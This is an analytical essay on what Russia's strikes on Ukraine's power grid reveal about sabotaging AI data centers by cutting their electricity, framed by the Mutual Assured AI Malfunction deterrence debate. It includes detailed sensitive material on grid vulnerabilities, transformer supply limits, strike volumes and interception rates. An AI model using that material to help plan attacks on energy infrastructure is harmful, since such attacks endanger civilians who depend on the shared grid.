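# What Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid shows about disabling AI data centers

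## Why Ukraine's grid is evidence about AI data centers

In October 2022, about eight months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia began a systematic attempt to cut the country's electricity. The campaign is now in its fifth winter. Russian missiles and drones have struck power plants, substations (sites where operators switch electricity between lines and change its voltage) and the large transformers inside them. Ukraine has responded with repairs, spare equipment, imported electricity and concrete shelters.

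Companies train and run the largest AI models at AI campuses, groups of data center buildings on one site that draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Some writers on deterrence expect that a state afraid of a rival's AI project would sabotage it. One tempting way to do so is to cut off the electricity without attacking the buildings. No state is publicly known to have tried this on an AI campus, so the nearest thing to evidence is Russia's campaign against Ukraine's national power grid.

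### From the power plant to a large user

A transformer beside a power plant raises the voltage to hundreds of kilovolts to reduce the energy lost in transmission. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current, so at ten times the voltage a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Ukraine's highest-voltage lines run at 750 and 330 kilovolts and belong to the transmission network, which the state company Ukrenergo operates. Closer to the users, other transformers lower the voltage, and local distribution networks carry the electricity to homes and shops. The transformers that link the 750 and 330 kilovolt lines to the lower levels are usually autotransformers, in which the two circuits share part of one winding, saving copper and steel.

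A steelworks or an AI campus draws too much power for street-level cables, so it typically takes its supply from the high-voltage network and lowers the voltage at its own substation. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, estimate that a conventional data center draws twenty megawatts or more, about as much as fifteen to twenty thousand American homes. They expect a single AI training run to need up to a gigawatt soon.

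A transformer consists of copper coils around an iron core, usually in a tank of oil. Those used for transmission are enormous and built to order, few factories in the world can make the largest, and delivery commonly takes more than a year. Replacement was even harder in Ukraine. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that much of the country's equipment follows Soviet designs that fewer and fewer companies make or use, and that Russia bombed some of the Ukrainian factories that still made it. Supply is also a concern in the United States. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry toward defense needs, and one of them covers grid infrastructure (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*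 (2026) also finds weak supply chains for the electrical equipment that AI data centers need.

A transmission grid is much sturdier than any of its parts because it is a mesh, with several routes between most substations. When one line or transformer goes out of service, the current automatically shifts to the remaining paths almost at once. Operators plan for such losses with a rule called N-1, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them.

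Several losses close together can overload the surviving lines. Protective switches then disconnect those lines, and the load moves to others, which may fail in turn. A grid can also break into "islands", each of which has to match its generation to its demand from second to second without help from its neighbors. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was apparently trying to split the grid into smaller islands, which would be less stable and easier to hit again. It cites a United Nations finding from March 2023 that missiles or drones had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 crucial high-voltage substations in government-held territory. The grid came close to collapse in late 2022 but did not collapse.

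But a mesh protects the network much more than it protects a single customer at its edge, who loses power when the last few connections fail, even if everything upstream still works.

### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

The best-known proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate everyone else. It argues that rivals who saw this coming would sabotage the project, and since each side can expect this of the other, neither gains by racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the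 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage escalates from espionage through covert tampering and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call physical attacks "likely unnecessary", and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes their proposal, acknowledges that they intend them as a last resort. But it warns that if AI projects became hard to hack and infiltrate, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, and a state might fire them at a data center it wrongly believed housed its rival's most advanced system.

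Hendrycks and colleagues say little about electricity in their chapter on deterrence. They mention "nearby power plants" as a possible target for cyberattack, and their diagram of the ladder puts physical strikes on data centers "or corresponding power plants" on a single rung. The chapter doesn't mention substations or transformers. It also doesn't describe cutting the power as milder than hitting the building, and the shared rung suggests, if anything, that they see the two as about equally grave. Other people added the idea that a grid strike (an attack on a data center's electricity supply) is a cheaper and gentler alternative to a direct strike (an attack on the data center itself).

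### Why cut the power

Electrical equipment is an attractive target partly because it stays in place. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes in discussing regulation that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but a site of several hundred megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and substations, among other things. Those requirements make a site easy to regulate, but also easy to find and hard to move out of range.

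Daily Kos' *Lights Out for Arab AI*, a post on a partisan American blog, is the bluntest public version of the military argument. It describes high-voltage transformers as machines of 100 to 400 tons that stand in open yards and take eighteen months to three years to replace, and it cites Ukraine as proof that they are the AI industry's weak point. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a more sober note for investors, also warns that damage to transformers or power delivery can disable a site whose servers are untouched.

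PitchBook's figures for construction time support the argument more strongly than the blog does. A company can usually build the shell of a very large data center in 18 to 24 months, but in major markets the wait for a grid connection pushes the total toward four to six years, so access to electricity already limits how fast data centers can be built.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models how destroying AI chips would affect a country's progress. In the model, hitting several dozen targets delays progress by roughly one to five years. Even losing 90 percent of a country's present computing power has a surprisingly small effect, because each year brings more new chips than the last. The defender recovers by replacing the lost chips and giving the surviving ones to its leading project. The model leaves out the power supply. Replacement limits what direct strikes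 achieve in the model, and an attacker who could keep new campuses from getting electricity would interfere with it. Ukraine's experience offers some evidence about whether an attacker could keep that up for long.

Cutting the power is also attractive because it is, or at least looks, restrained. The LessWrong post suggests that a state could present a small strike as a limited act and pair it with an offer to negotiate. A power cut seems to fit that description well, because the chips survive, the power can be restored, and there may be no burned-out building to show on the news.

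Cutting a data center's power has significant drawbacks for the attacker. It spares the victim's chips, but that also means the project resumes when the power returns. The project may not stop at all, since Vogt and Kollars note that data centers typically keep industrial-scale standby generators and that the new giant campuses are getting dedicated power supplies.

The claim that attacking the grid shows restraint looks even weaker. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate by the researcher Oscar Delaney, puts hiring criminals to damage grid connections at the same level of escalation as hiring them to blow up a data center. It puts missile strikes on either the grid or data centers at a higher level. The level depends on the method of attack and hardly at all on whether the target is a transformer or a server hall. Substations on the transmission network also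 tend to serve more than one customer, so attacking one may cut power to homes and hospitals as well as the data center.

Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that attacking a power grid is a low level of escalation. They use the American grid to make a different point, that a threat can work without a precise red line. They say US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has been willing to test how destructive the attack would have to be.

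Other critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the whole scheme. They object that nobody can say which step in AI development should trigger an attack, that the victim could rebuild or train its model elsewhere, and that a state unsure whether its sabotage would succeed cannot threaten it convincingly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that protecting an AI project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that the threat alone slows a rival down. Delaney, writing alone, multiplies his estimates for the three steps of the argument (70, 60 and 60 percent) and gets about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks delay AI by at least six months.

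Ukraine's grid can help show whether the sabotage would succeed, because it is evidence of how much electricity a determined attacker can cut off by hitting substations and transformers, and for how long. It cannot settle most of this dispute, which is about what leaders would believe and dare to do.

### Ukraine as a test case

*The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (Conflict and Environment Observatory, CEOBS, 2026) cites a conservative count of 27 direct attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March. In October Ukraine struck three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of them shut down completely. Kyiv called the strikes a response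 to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026). *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) ranks power disruption beside physical and cyber attack among the most acute threats to AI data centers. Direct attacks on data centers are recent, but the long record of deliberate power disruption comes from Ukraine's ordinary grid.

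The Congressional Research Service calls Ukraine a "singular example" of defense against sustained attack on infrastructure. Ukrenergo, the United Nations, the World Bank and the Kyiv School of Economics have all supplied figures on outages or damage. American emergency exercises often assume a single shock to a fully working grid, whereas Ukraine has had to run a damaged grid for years while Russia kept damaging it. Russia's choice of targets is also relevant to data centers. The Service counted 585 attacks on electricity infrastructure in the first year of the full-scale war, of which 566 hit lines and substations and 19 hit power plants.

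Ukraine also offers a test of the cyberattack step. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours. A more automated attack in 2016 largely failed, partly because of the attackers' programming errors, and in April 2022 Ukrainian defenders caught a third attack, aimed at nine substations, before it did much damage. Bombing did far more harm than these cyberattacks. This is weak evidence about what a cyberattack on a grid could do today, because it covers one country up to early 2024 and AI has changed hacking a good deal since.

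Ukraine's record has three serious limits as evidence about AI campuses. First, Russia had to overwhelm a meshed grid to black out a whole country, while an attacker only has to isolate one customer to cut off a campus, so the survival of Ukraine's grid doesn't prove that a campus would keep its power. Second, a country cannot move its demand elsewhere, but the owner of a campus sometimes can. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Connor Martin, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Amazon never recovered access to what it had hosted only at two of the data centers Iran hit, yet most of its customers resumed operations in other regions. Third, the two attackers would measure success differently. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged Russia's first winter campaign a strategic failure because it did not force Ukraine to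 negotiate. A state trying to delay an AI project would count the months of lost computing, and might be satisfied even if its attacks forced no negotiations.

The people who lost power in Ukraine were mostly civilians, so the outage statistics are mostly about households. By one estimate, the average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks between October 10 and the end of December 2022. Operators can spread a shortage across households with rolling blackouts of a few hours each, but a data center campus is a single very large load. A government that thought AI vital might keep the campus running while whole districts had no power, or might shut it off early to spare them. The closest Ukrainian parallel is heavy industry. Major plants with intact production lines had to cut output for lack of electricity, which shows that a large user can lose production even if the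 bombing doesn't damage it.

Finally, Russia borders Ukraine and has had years to attack its grid. The two countries' grids were synchronized until the invasion, and the strikes appeared to the Congressional Research Service to be the work of people with expert knowledge of the system. Russia could attack hundreds of times and hit what Ukraine had repaired. A state across an ocean would have a much harder time. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* considers a Chinese first strike on American AI sites almost infeasible. Such a state might manage one wave of strikes, but it would need repeated waves to achieve what Russia did, and after the second or third it could hardly keep calling them limited sabotage.

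## What Russia fired at the grid and how much supply it cut

Russia launched its first big wave of missiles at the grid on October 10, 2022, and Ukraine had dealt with the consequences within a day. Another wave on November 23 cut off power to two-thirds of the country's consumers, and a fifth of those still had none a week later. Both figures come from *On the verge of blackout* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

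Russia has since fired many more weapons and changed its targets. It concentrated on transmission substations in the first winter, turned to power plants in spring 2024, and since autumn 2025 has attacked almost every part of the system at once.

### Substations in the first winter

Russia's sixth wave of strikes, on November 15, 2022, was the largest until then, with about 100 missiles. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who ran Ukrenergo at the time, said Russia had aimed mainly at the company's substations and damaged 15 of its facilities in a day. He said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia damages almost all Ukrainian thermal and hydroelectric power plants* that Russia had by then hit almost every important substation, some of them three, five or even eight times. Repair crews went out as soon as the all-clear sounded, and four days later Ukrenergo could return to scheduled blackouts.

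Eight days after that attack, Russia fired fewer weapons and did far more harm. OSW's *Surviving the winter* (2022) counts 78 missiles and drones in the wave of November 23, which knocked out at least 16 facilities. The ones it lists are substations, hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants (which make both electricity and hot water for district heating). The grid split into several islands, which forced Ukrenergo to halt every reactor then running in the nuclear plants that Kyiv controlled. The size of a wave is therefore a poor guide to the blackout that follows. Earlier strikes probably explain most of the difference between the two waves, since a grid that has already lost its spare routes can break up from damage it would have absorbed in October.

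After the wave of December 16, national electricity consumption fell by more than half, and four days later 80 percent of the Kyiv region still had no supply. The average household's five weeks without electricity, out of not quite twelve between October 10 and the end of the year, work out at about ten hours a day. An AI campus with no backup power that went dark whenever the average household did would have lost about 35 full-power days. (A full-power day is the computing that a campus does in one day at full electricity supply.)

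Russia fired more than 1,200 missiles and drones at key energy facilities during the season and scored more than 250 hits, according to Ukrenergo's tally in Ukrinform's *Russians fired over 1,200 missiles, drones at key energy facilities across Ukraine*. About one in five weapons therefore hit. The rest were stopped by air defenses, missed or failed, and the tally doesn't separate the three. Russia attacked 70 percent of the damaged facilities at least twice, according to Ukrenergo findings reported by the Ukrainian news site Mezha.

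Ukrenergo's ratio compares like with like, so it is better than the much lower one implied by UNDP and the World Bank's *Ukraine Energy Damage Assessment* (2023). The assessment cites Ukrainian government estimates of more than 1,500 missiles and drones launched at energy infrastructure and more than 100 missile hits on large energy facilities, or about one hit for every fifteen launches. The 1,500 includes drones, but the 100 leaves out drone hits and all hits on smaller facilities. Ukrenergo's ratio does come from the company under attack, and outsiders had little means of checking it.

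Russia was firing at fixed sites it knew well in a neighboring country, yet only one in five of its weapons got through, and it attacked most of the facilities it damaged more than once. This suggests that a single discreet strike is unlikely to cut a campus's power.

### Why "damaged" does not mean "off"

Ukrenergo said the winter's attacks had damaged 43 percent of its main network. This is almost certainly the same figure as the United Nations count of 41 damaged substations out of 94 (43.6 percent). A table in the UNDP and World Bank assessment lists the 41 beside 53 substations "currently working/available", which makes it look as if Ukraine had lost nearly half its transmission network.

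When Ukrenergo reported that 43 percent of its network had been damaged, it also said that 80 percent of the damaged part was working again at least partially, that power plants were meeting demand, and that it had no need to impose outages. If the other 20 percent of the damaged part was still out, about 9 percent of the whole network was carrying no power.

Part of the gap comes from how people count damaged substations. A large substation has several transformers, many switches and a number of lines, but the whole site counts as damaged if a strike wrecks one transformer. The count is cumulative, so it still includes a site after crews repair it. The grid is also a mesh, so when a site goes dark, current can often reach the same customers by another route.

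Ukraine also needed less electricity than before. The economy shrank by about 30 percent in 2022, and more than eight million people had left for neighboring countries, according to the UNDP and World Bank assessment. A grid with a lot of broken equipment could meet that lower demand, at least once the cold had passed.

A partially damaged substation, such as one that has lost one of its transformers, can pass on less power and has less in reserve, so the next hit does more harm. Plenty of undamaged equipment was also off during the winter. The reactors that stopped on November 23 were intact, and so were the factories that had to cut production for lack of electricity. An AI campus can likewise lose its supply because of damage far away, and it can keep its supply even when the nearest substation is listed as damaged.

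Missile and drone strikes account for at most about 12 of the 22 gigawatts of available generating capacity that Ukraine lost in 2022. The assessment reports that capacity fell from 36 to 13.9 gigawatts and attributes the 61 percent drop to missile and drone damage, but it also says that about 10 gigawatts of installed capacity were in territory that Russian troops had occupied, including the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine therefore lost much of the rest to ground troops, which a state trying to sabotage a distant AI project would not have.

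### Power plants from spring 2024

Olga Khakova and three co-authors, writing for the Modern War Institute, say Russia changed targets in 2024 because its attacks on substations had failed. Ukrainian engineers kept routing power around destroyed substations, so Russia began attacking the turbine halls, boiler houses and control systems of the big thermal and hydroelectric plants. Rerouting cannot replace electricity that a plant no longer generates, and a ruined turbine hall takes far longer to replace than a substation takes to patch.

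United Nations human rights monitors recorded nine coordinated waves of attacks between March 22 and August 31, 2024, reaching 20 of the 24 regions under government control. According to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), which summarizes the monitors' findings, the waves destroyed about 9 gigawatts of capacity. By June, 73 percent of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation. Khakova and colleagues compare the 9 gigawatts with a winter peak demand of 18.5 gigawatts. Some cities went without power for 12 hours or more a day in midsummer, even with no demand for heating.

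DiXi Group, a Kyiv research organization that keeps the most detailed public count of the campaign, also puts the year's loss at more than 9 gigawatts. Energy Map's *DiXi Group calculated mass attacks on the energy system of Ukraine* (2024) lists 25 massive attacks from September 2022 to September 2024: 11 in 2022, five in 2023 and nine in 2024. Russia used more than 1,400 missiles and 500 drones in these attacks, an average of about 76 weapons each. If the nine attacks of 2024 were of average size, Russia used about 700 weapons that year, fewer than Ukrenergo counted in the first winter, to cut supply equal to half of Ukraine's winter peak demand.

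Losing power plants threatens everyone on the grid, while losing a substation cuts off only the customers who depend on it. When supply falls short, the operator has to disconnect customers until demand matches it. If demand is 18 gigawatts and the plants can deliver 12, a third of demand has to be off at any moment, so each customer is without power for eight hours a day if everyone takes turns. If the government exempts 4 gigawatts of hospitals, waterworks, railways and arms factories, the customers who make up the other 14 gigawatts are each without power for more than ten hours a day.

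An AI campus would have a place in that queue for power cuts, but its government could exempt it. Russia's most damaging action against Ukraine's supply is therefore an imprecise way to cut power to a single customer.

Damage estimates point to the same change of target. In March 2023, the UNDP and World Bank assessment put damage at $3.9 billion for generation, about $1.9 billion for transmission and about $0.4 billion for distribution. Three years later, UNN's *Ukraine's energy sector lost $24.8 billion in 4 years*, citing a government communications center, put it at $14.2 billion for generation, $2.3 billion for transmission and $0.7 billion for distribution. Generation damage more than tripled, while transmission damage grew by about a fifth. The two estimates may value equipment differently, and the earlier one includes some assets in occupied territory, but these accounting differences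 alone can't explain such a large gap.

Estimates of lost generating capacity are inconsistent. DiXi Group puts losses to occupation and attack at about 21 gigawatts in 2022 and 2023 and another 9 in 2024, for a total of 30, while UNN reports 27 gigawatts for all four years. Russia hit some generating units again after Ukraine rebuilt them, so a running total may count the same unit twice. DiXi Group's summary that about two-thirds of prewar capacity has been occupied, damaged or destroyed is more reliable than any of these totals.

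### The combined attacks of 2025–26

In early autumn 2025, outages were regional and lasted several hours at most. OSW (2025) attributed the limited disruption to the shelters Ukraine had built around important transmission equipment and to new and repaired generating capacity.

That changed within weeks. Russia first attacked gas production, and on October 3 it temporarily knocked out about 60 percent of Ukraine's extraction, according to Rochan Consulting's *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI*, a military analyst's review of the campaign. From late October it concentrated on electricity and heat. The table shows four of the big attacks on electricity. The October figures come from DiXi Group's *War in Ukraine* (2025), a weekly bulletin, the November figures from Power Magazine's *Europe's Grid Is Already a Hybrid War Target*, and the December figures from an OSW bulletin and OSW's *A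 devastating blow to Kyiv's energy infrastructure. Day 1406 of the war*.

| Date (2025) | Missiles and drones launched | Reported stopped | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 10 | 497 | 420 | Emergency outages for hundreds of thousands of consumers |
| November 8 | 495 | – | 25 locations hit, power cut across five regions |
| December 5–7 (two nights) | 950 | – | Hourly outages across the country, limits on industry |
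| December 27 | 559 | 503 | More than 1.1 million customers around Kyiv cut off |

Russia's attack on November 8 cut the output of one state-owned generating company to zero, according to Rochan Consulting. The early December attacks come closest of the four to what a large industrial user would fear, because the authorities restricted electricity use by industry and business as well as households.

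Kyiv was hit hardest that winter. On December 27 the eastern half of the city lost power and a third of the capital lost its heating. Utilities reconnected nearly all of the 1.1 million customers within 24 hours, but the western districts still had scheduled power cuts. The damage in the eastern half was so great that, three days later, the energy ministry said it could not return even to scheduled cuts.

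Russia then made Kyiv and its surroundings the main target of four mass strikes in January 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia massively shells energy sector over 60 times in 4 years* (2026), an agency report on DiXi Group's data. Ukraine's government declared a state of emergency in the electricity sector on January 16. Operators had used blackouts in earlier years to get through difficult periods, but DiXi Group's analysts wrote that blackouts had now become the normal way of running the system.

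DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, had said on December 24 that half of generating capacity was damaged and that Ukrainians were without power for up to 20 hours a day. Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* gives up to 18 hours for major cities over the winter. These are worst cases, so they aren't directly comparable to the first winter's household average of ten hours. Cold weather also contributed by raising demand when supply was short, and *How Russia's Scorched-Earth Attacks Put Ukraine's Power Grid Near Collapse* (2026) describes the winter as Ukraine's coldest in a decade. But the same article cites 15 large-scale attacks between December and February, more than three times the average of the previous three winters, and cold alone would not have caused 18-hour blackouts.

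Russia kept striking substations after it began attacking power plants. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, counted 151 strikes on substations and 49 on thermal power plants since the beginning of October 2025, as well as attacks on 11 hydroelectric plants and 45 large combined heat and power plants.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, 58 percent of the strikes verified by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, hit small substations, which mostly feed local distribution networks. The share was 31 percent in the same months a year earlier. The group maps strikes from videos whose location it has confirmed, and had mapped 270 when Reuters reported its data in May 2026.

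Joshua Scriven, a researcher at the Centre, attributes the shift to the supply of drones. Before 2025 Russia had to save them up for a large attack. Once it could send more than a hundred on an average day, it had some to spare for minor targets between large attacks. Ukraine also has far too many small sites to defend. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs an energy research center in Kyiv, estimates that there are more than 3,000 smaller transformers, compared with 115 to 120 high-voltage substations. The shelters at the large substations may also have pushed Russia toward the small ones.

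These percentages may overstate the share of strikes that hit small substations. The data include only strikes that someone filmed, and small substations tend to stand near homes, where people are more likely to film. This bias is less likely to explain the rise from one winter to the next, because filming habits would have had to change a great deal in a year.

The shift has limited importance for an AI campus. Scriven says that hitting distribution substations causes local problems for tens of thousands of people at a time but has little effect on the wider grid. A campus that takes its power from the high-voltage network doesn't depend on those substations, so much of that winter's hardship came from attacks that would have left such a campus running.

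### Munitions, attacks and interceptions

DiXi Group counts about 2,800 missiles and drones in massive attacks on Ukraine's energy system from 2022 through 2024, and about 12,800 from the start of 2025 to February 24, 2026. If the first period starts with the campaign in October 2022, the rate rose about ninefold, from about 100 weapons a month to more than 900. Individual attacks also grew. DiXi Group had counted 25 massive attacks by September 2024 and 64 by February 2026. The first 25 averaged 76 weapons each, and the next 39 averaged about 350.

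DiXi Group says it includes an attack in these figures if the energy ministry or Ukrenergo called it "massive", and that it takes the number of weapons from the Ukrainian Air Force. The Air Force reports everything launched in a raid, including weapons bound for airfields or arms factories, so the energy total is probably too high for the nights it covers. But the total leaves out smaller attacks on other days, including many of the drone attacks on small substations.

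Other published totals are much larger, mostly because they cover everything Russia launched at Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War put the 2025 total at more than 54,000 long-range drones and 1,900 missiles, according to Slovo pro Slovo. Even if all 12,800 weapons DiXi Group counted had fallen in 2025, they would be less than a quarter of that. The Ukrainian defense ministry's total of 27,000 Shahed-type drones (cheap, long-range drones that fly into their targets and explode) and 1,000 missiles between November 2025 and March 2026 also covers every kind of target. Power Magazine repeats a claim that by September 2023 some 6,500 missiles and 3,500 drones had destroyed half of Ukraine's energy infrastructure. A year later, DiXi Group had counted only about 1,400 missiles in massive energy attacks, so the 6,500 must be close to everything Russia had fired, and it is misleading to attribute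 the energy damage to all of them.

Counts of attacks vary even more than counts of weapons. DiXi Group counts 64 massive attacks over four years. Power Magazine, citing a report by the European industry group Eurelectric, gives 1,065 attacks on energy infrastructure through the end of 2024, a figure from the conflict database ACLED, and 1,225 in 2025. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) gives the energy ministry's total as nearly 6,000 since the start of the full-scale war. These numbers don't really contradict one another, because a raid like that of November 8 is one attack in DiXi Group's count but would be 25 in a count of places. Only a series from a single source can show a trend, and both DiXi Group's series and the one in Power Magazine rise steeply in 2025.

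Sources disagree most about interception rates. Reports from Ukraine's Air Force imply that it stopped 85 percent of the weapons on October 10, 2025, and 90 percent on December 27. DTEK told Eurelectric that the rate was 60 to 70 percent, and that Russia fires so many weapons that the few that get through are still fatal. Rochan Consulting calculates that Ukraine stopped an average of 46 percent of the missiles in a salvo before June 2025 and about 34 percent afterward.

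These figures can all be roughly right. Drones outnumber missiles so heavily that the overall interception rate depends mostly on them. If Russia launched 500 drones and 30 missiles in one night, and Ukraine stopped 475 drones but only five missiles, the rate would be 91 percent even though 25 missiles had landed. The Air Force's totals also include drones that carry little or no explosive. Of the 519 drones launched on December 27, 300 were Shahed-type strike drones, and many of the others were probably decoys. DTEK doesn't explain its estimate, but presumably bases it on what reaches energy sites. Rochan Consulting's average gives a salvo of three missiles the same weight as one of sixty. Ukraine still stopped about two-thirds of the missiles in large salvos, so the falling average partly reflects a change in the size of salvos. The firm warns that the Air Force's reports have become harder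 to interpret, and advises readers to trust the trends more than the exact numbers.

Despite this uncertainty, many more weapons got through in 2025–26 than in the earlier years, because Russia fired so many more. In the earlier years, it fired about 100 a month and one in five arrived, which means about 20 arrivals a month. In 2025–26, it fired more than 900 a month, which means roughly 90 arrivals a month if the Air Force's 90 percent figure is right and 270 to 370 if DTEK's range is.

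Russia fired many times more weapons at an already battered country, but the blackouts did not lengthen nearly as much. The average household lost power for ten hours a day in late 2022, and the worst-hit places lost it for 18 to 20 hours a day in 2025–26. These are different measures, but a fourfold increase from ten hours is impossible in a 24-hour day. Ukraine's repairs, imports and shelters explain part of the gap, and Russian restraint may explain some of it too. Rochan Consulting observes that Russia has repeatedly stopped short of collapsing the grid completely, and suggests that a government hoping to control Ukraine may not want to inherit a country without electricity. If so, the record understates what a less restrained attacker could do.

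### The autumn of 2026

Ukraine entered its fifth winter of attacks with little spare capacity. In August 2026 Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament to expect 21 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. Demand had peaked at 18 gigawatts the previous winter, and at the end of the summer the country had only about 15 gigawatts of capacity.

Russia resumed its mass attacks around the start of September. On the night of October 13 it significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to figures from President Volodymyr Zelensky cited in Global Rift. Ukrenergo brought back rolling blackouts. On November 3 Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles in an attack that *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) calls the year's largest mass attack on energy. The attack struck substations,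 transmission equipment and power plants across ten regions, and three of DTEK's thermal plants stopped generating.

Shmyhal told parliament that between September and October 30 Russia carried out more than 350 attacks and damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment at substations and power plants (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб'єктах* (ForUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same speech, adds that about 350 of those pieces were total losses, so more than half of the damaged equipment could, at least in principle, return to service.

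Three weeks later the ministry's count had passed 1,000 strikes, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026), and by December 7 it had passed 1,500, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *1500 russiske angrep på ukrainsk infrastruktur siden september* (2026). The ministry probably changed what it counts, since the totals would otherwise mean that the pace jumped from about six attacks a day to about thirty. Even on November 3, the day of the year's biggest attack, it reported just over 20 strikes in 24 hours, and an ordinary day later that month can hardly have been worse. The pace may well have risen too, but these numbers don't show by how much.

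This autumn's damage reports list sites, equipment and customers but not the gigawatts lost, so outages are the best available measure of the lost supply. In the second half of November, most regions cut power on hourly schedules to save it for essential facilities. ABC News describes an elderly woman in Kyiv who had electricity for only a few hours a day. The strikes continued on November 30, when Russia hit energy sites in six regions, according to ABC News' *Russian air attacks hit Ukrainian energy sites in 6 regions* (2026).

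A document that surfaced that autumn may show what Russia was trying to achieve. Shmyhal showed European politicians what he described as an intercepted plan of the Russian Defense Ministry. The New York Times obtained a copy but could not verify that it was genuine, according to Meduza's *The New York Times obtains a purported Russian plan* (2026). RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, also obtained a document and published its own account, *A Russian Blueprint For A Cold, Dark Winter In Ukraine*. Zelensky appeared to confirm the plan in an interview, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia aims to plunge Ukraine into winter darkness*, but this adds little evidence that the plan is genuine, because his government supplied the document and had a strong reason to alarm its allies.

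The stated aim was to deprive Ukraine's big cities of electricity, heat and water. Russia would first cut off imports from Europe, then hydroelectric power and finally the output of the nuclear plants. Electricity and heat supplies to Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa would fall by 90 percent, and the country would lose nearly 15 gigawatts of capacity, almost all it had at the end of the summer.

Meduza's *Russia plans winter strikes to cut off electricity, heat, and water* (2026) reports that Russian planners expected to use about 940 missiles, drones and bombs on the three cities, and thought that a month of strikes at that intensity would destroy the energy system. *Russia has a plan for Ukraine this winter, Ukraine says* (Stanovych, 2026) gives a figure of up to 1,000 weapons against 60 sites. If the total is meant to cover the whole month, it is about what Russia was already launching each month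 in the attacks DiXi Group counts as massive, which had failed to destroy the system. The planners would then have been counting on better concentration of the strikes or on a weaker opponent. A weaker opponent is plausible, because Ukraine was short of interceptors and Kyiv's three combined heat and power plants, which could generate about 1.3 gigawatts before the war, were down to about half a gigawatt.

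If genuine, the document is good evidence of what Russia wanted and how much it was ready to fire, but it is poor evidence that the plan would work. In late November most regions had hourly outage schedules, which left customers with power for part of the day. That is far short of a 90 percent loss, though the coldest months were still to come. The planned scale still matters for AI deterrence. After four years of practice against a neighboring country, Russian planners apparently thought they needed close to a thousand weapons to black out three cities. A data center campus is a far smaller target than a city, but a state that used Russia's method would still be planning an air campaign.

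## How Ukraine restored supply

Ukraine usually reconnects most customers long before it replaces the equipment Russia has destroyed. Operators first isolate the damaged equipment and route power around it, which takes minutes or hours. They then ration the remaining supply while crews make what repairs they can. Replacing a transformer can take years, and a customer as large as an AI campus may need the new one before it can run at full power.

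### From switching to replacement

Isolating damaged equipment is largely automatic. When a strike short-circuits a transformer or a line, protective relays detect the fault and open the switches around it within a fraction of a second. Current shifts automatically to any connected paths that remain. Operators then work out what still functions and can add other paths by closing switches that normally stay open, bringing an idle transformer into use, or feeding a district through lower-voltage lines. If a second route exists, restoring supply takes minutes to hours and needs no new equipment.

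Ukraine's grid has many alternative routes for power. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025), a study for a Tallinn think tank, attributes much of the grid's survival to a large network that combines lines of several voltages and had plenty of reserve capacity when the war began.

If the new route can't carry enough power, or the power plants can't meet demand, operators ration the remaining power through rolling blackouts, on schedules that Ukrenergo draws up with local authorities. When the whole system could collapse, Ukrenergo's dispatchers also order emergency shutdowns. The government keeps a list of sites with guaranteed supply, which covers the army, arms factories and essential services, and requires those sites to have backup power for emergencies.

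From October 2023, large companies could avoid the outages by importing a set share of the electricity they used. The required share was at first 30 to 50 percent, depending on the season, and rose to 80 percent in August 2024. Importing only helps a company whose connection is intact, but the policy suggests that an AI company could end its own outages by buying imports well before a national shortage ended.

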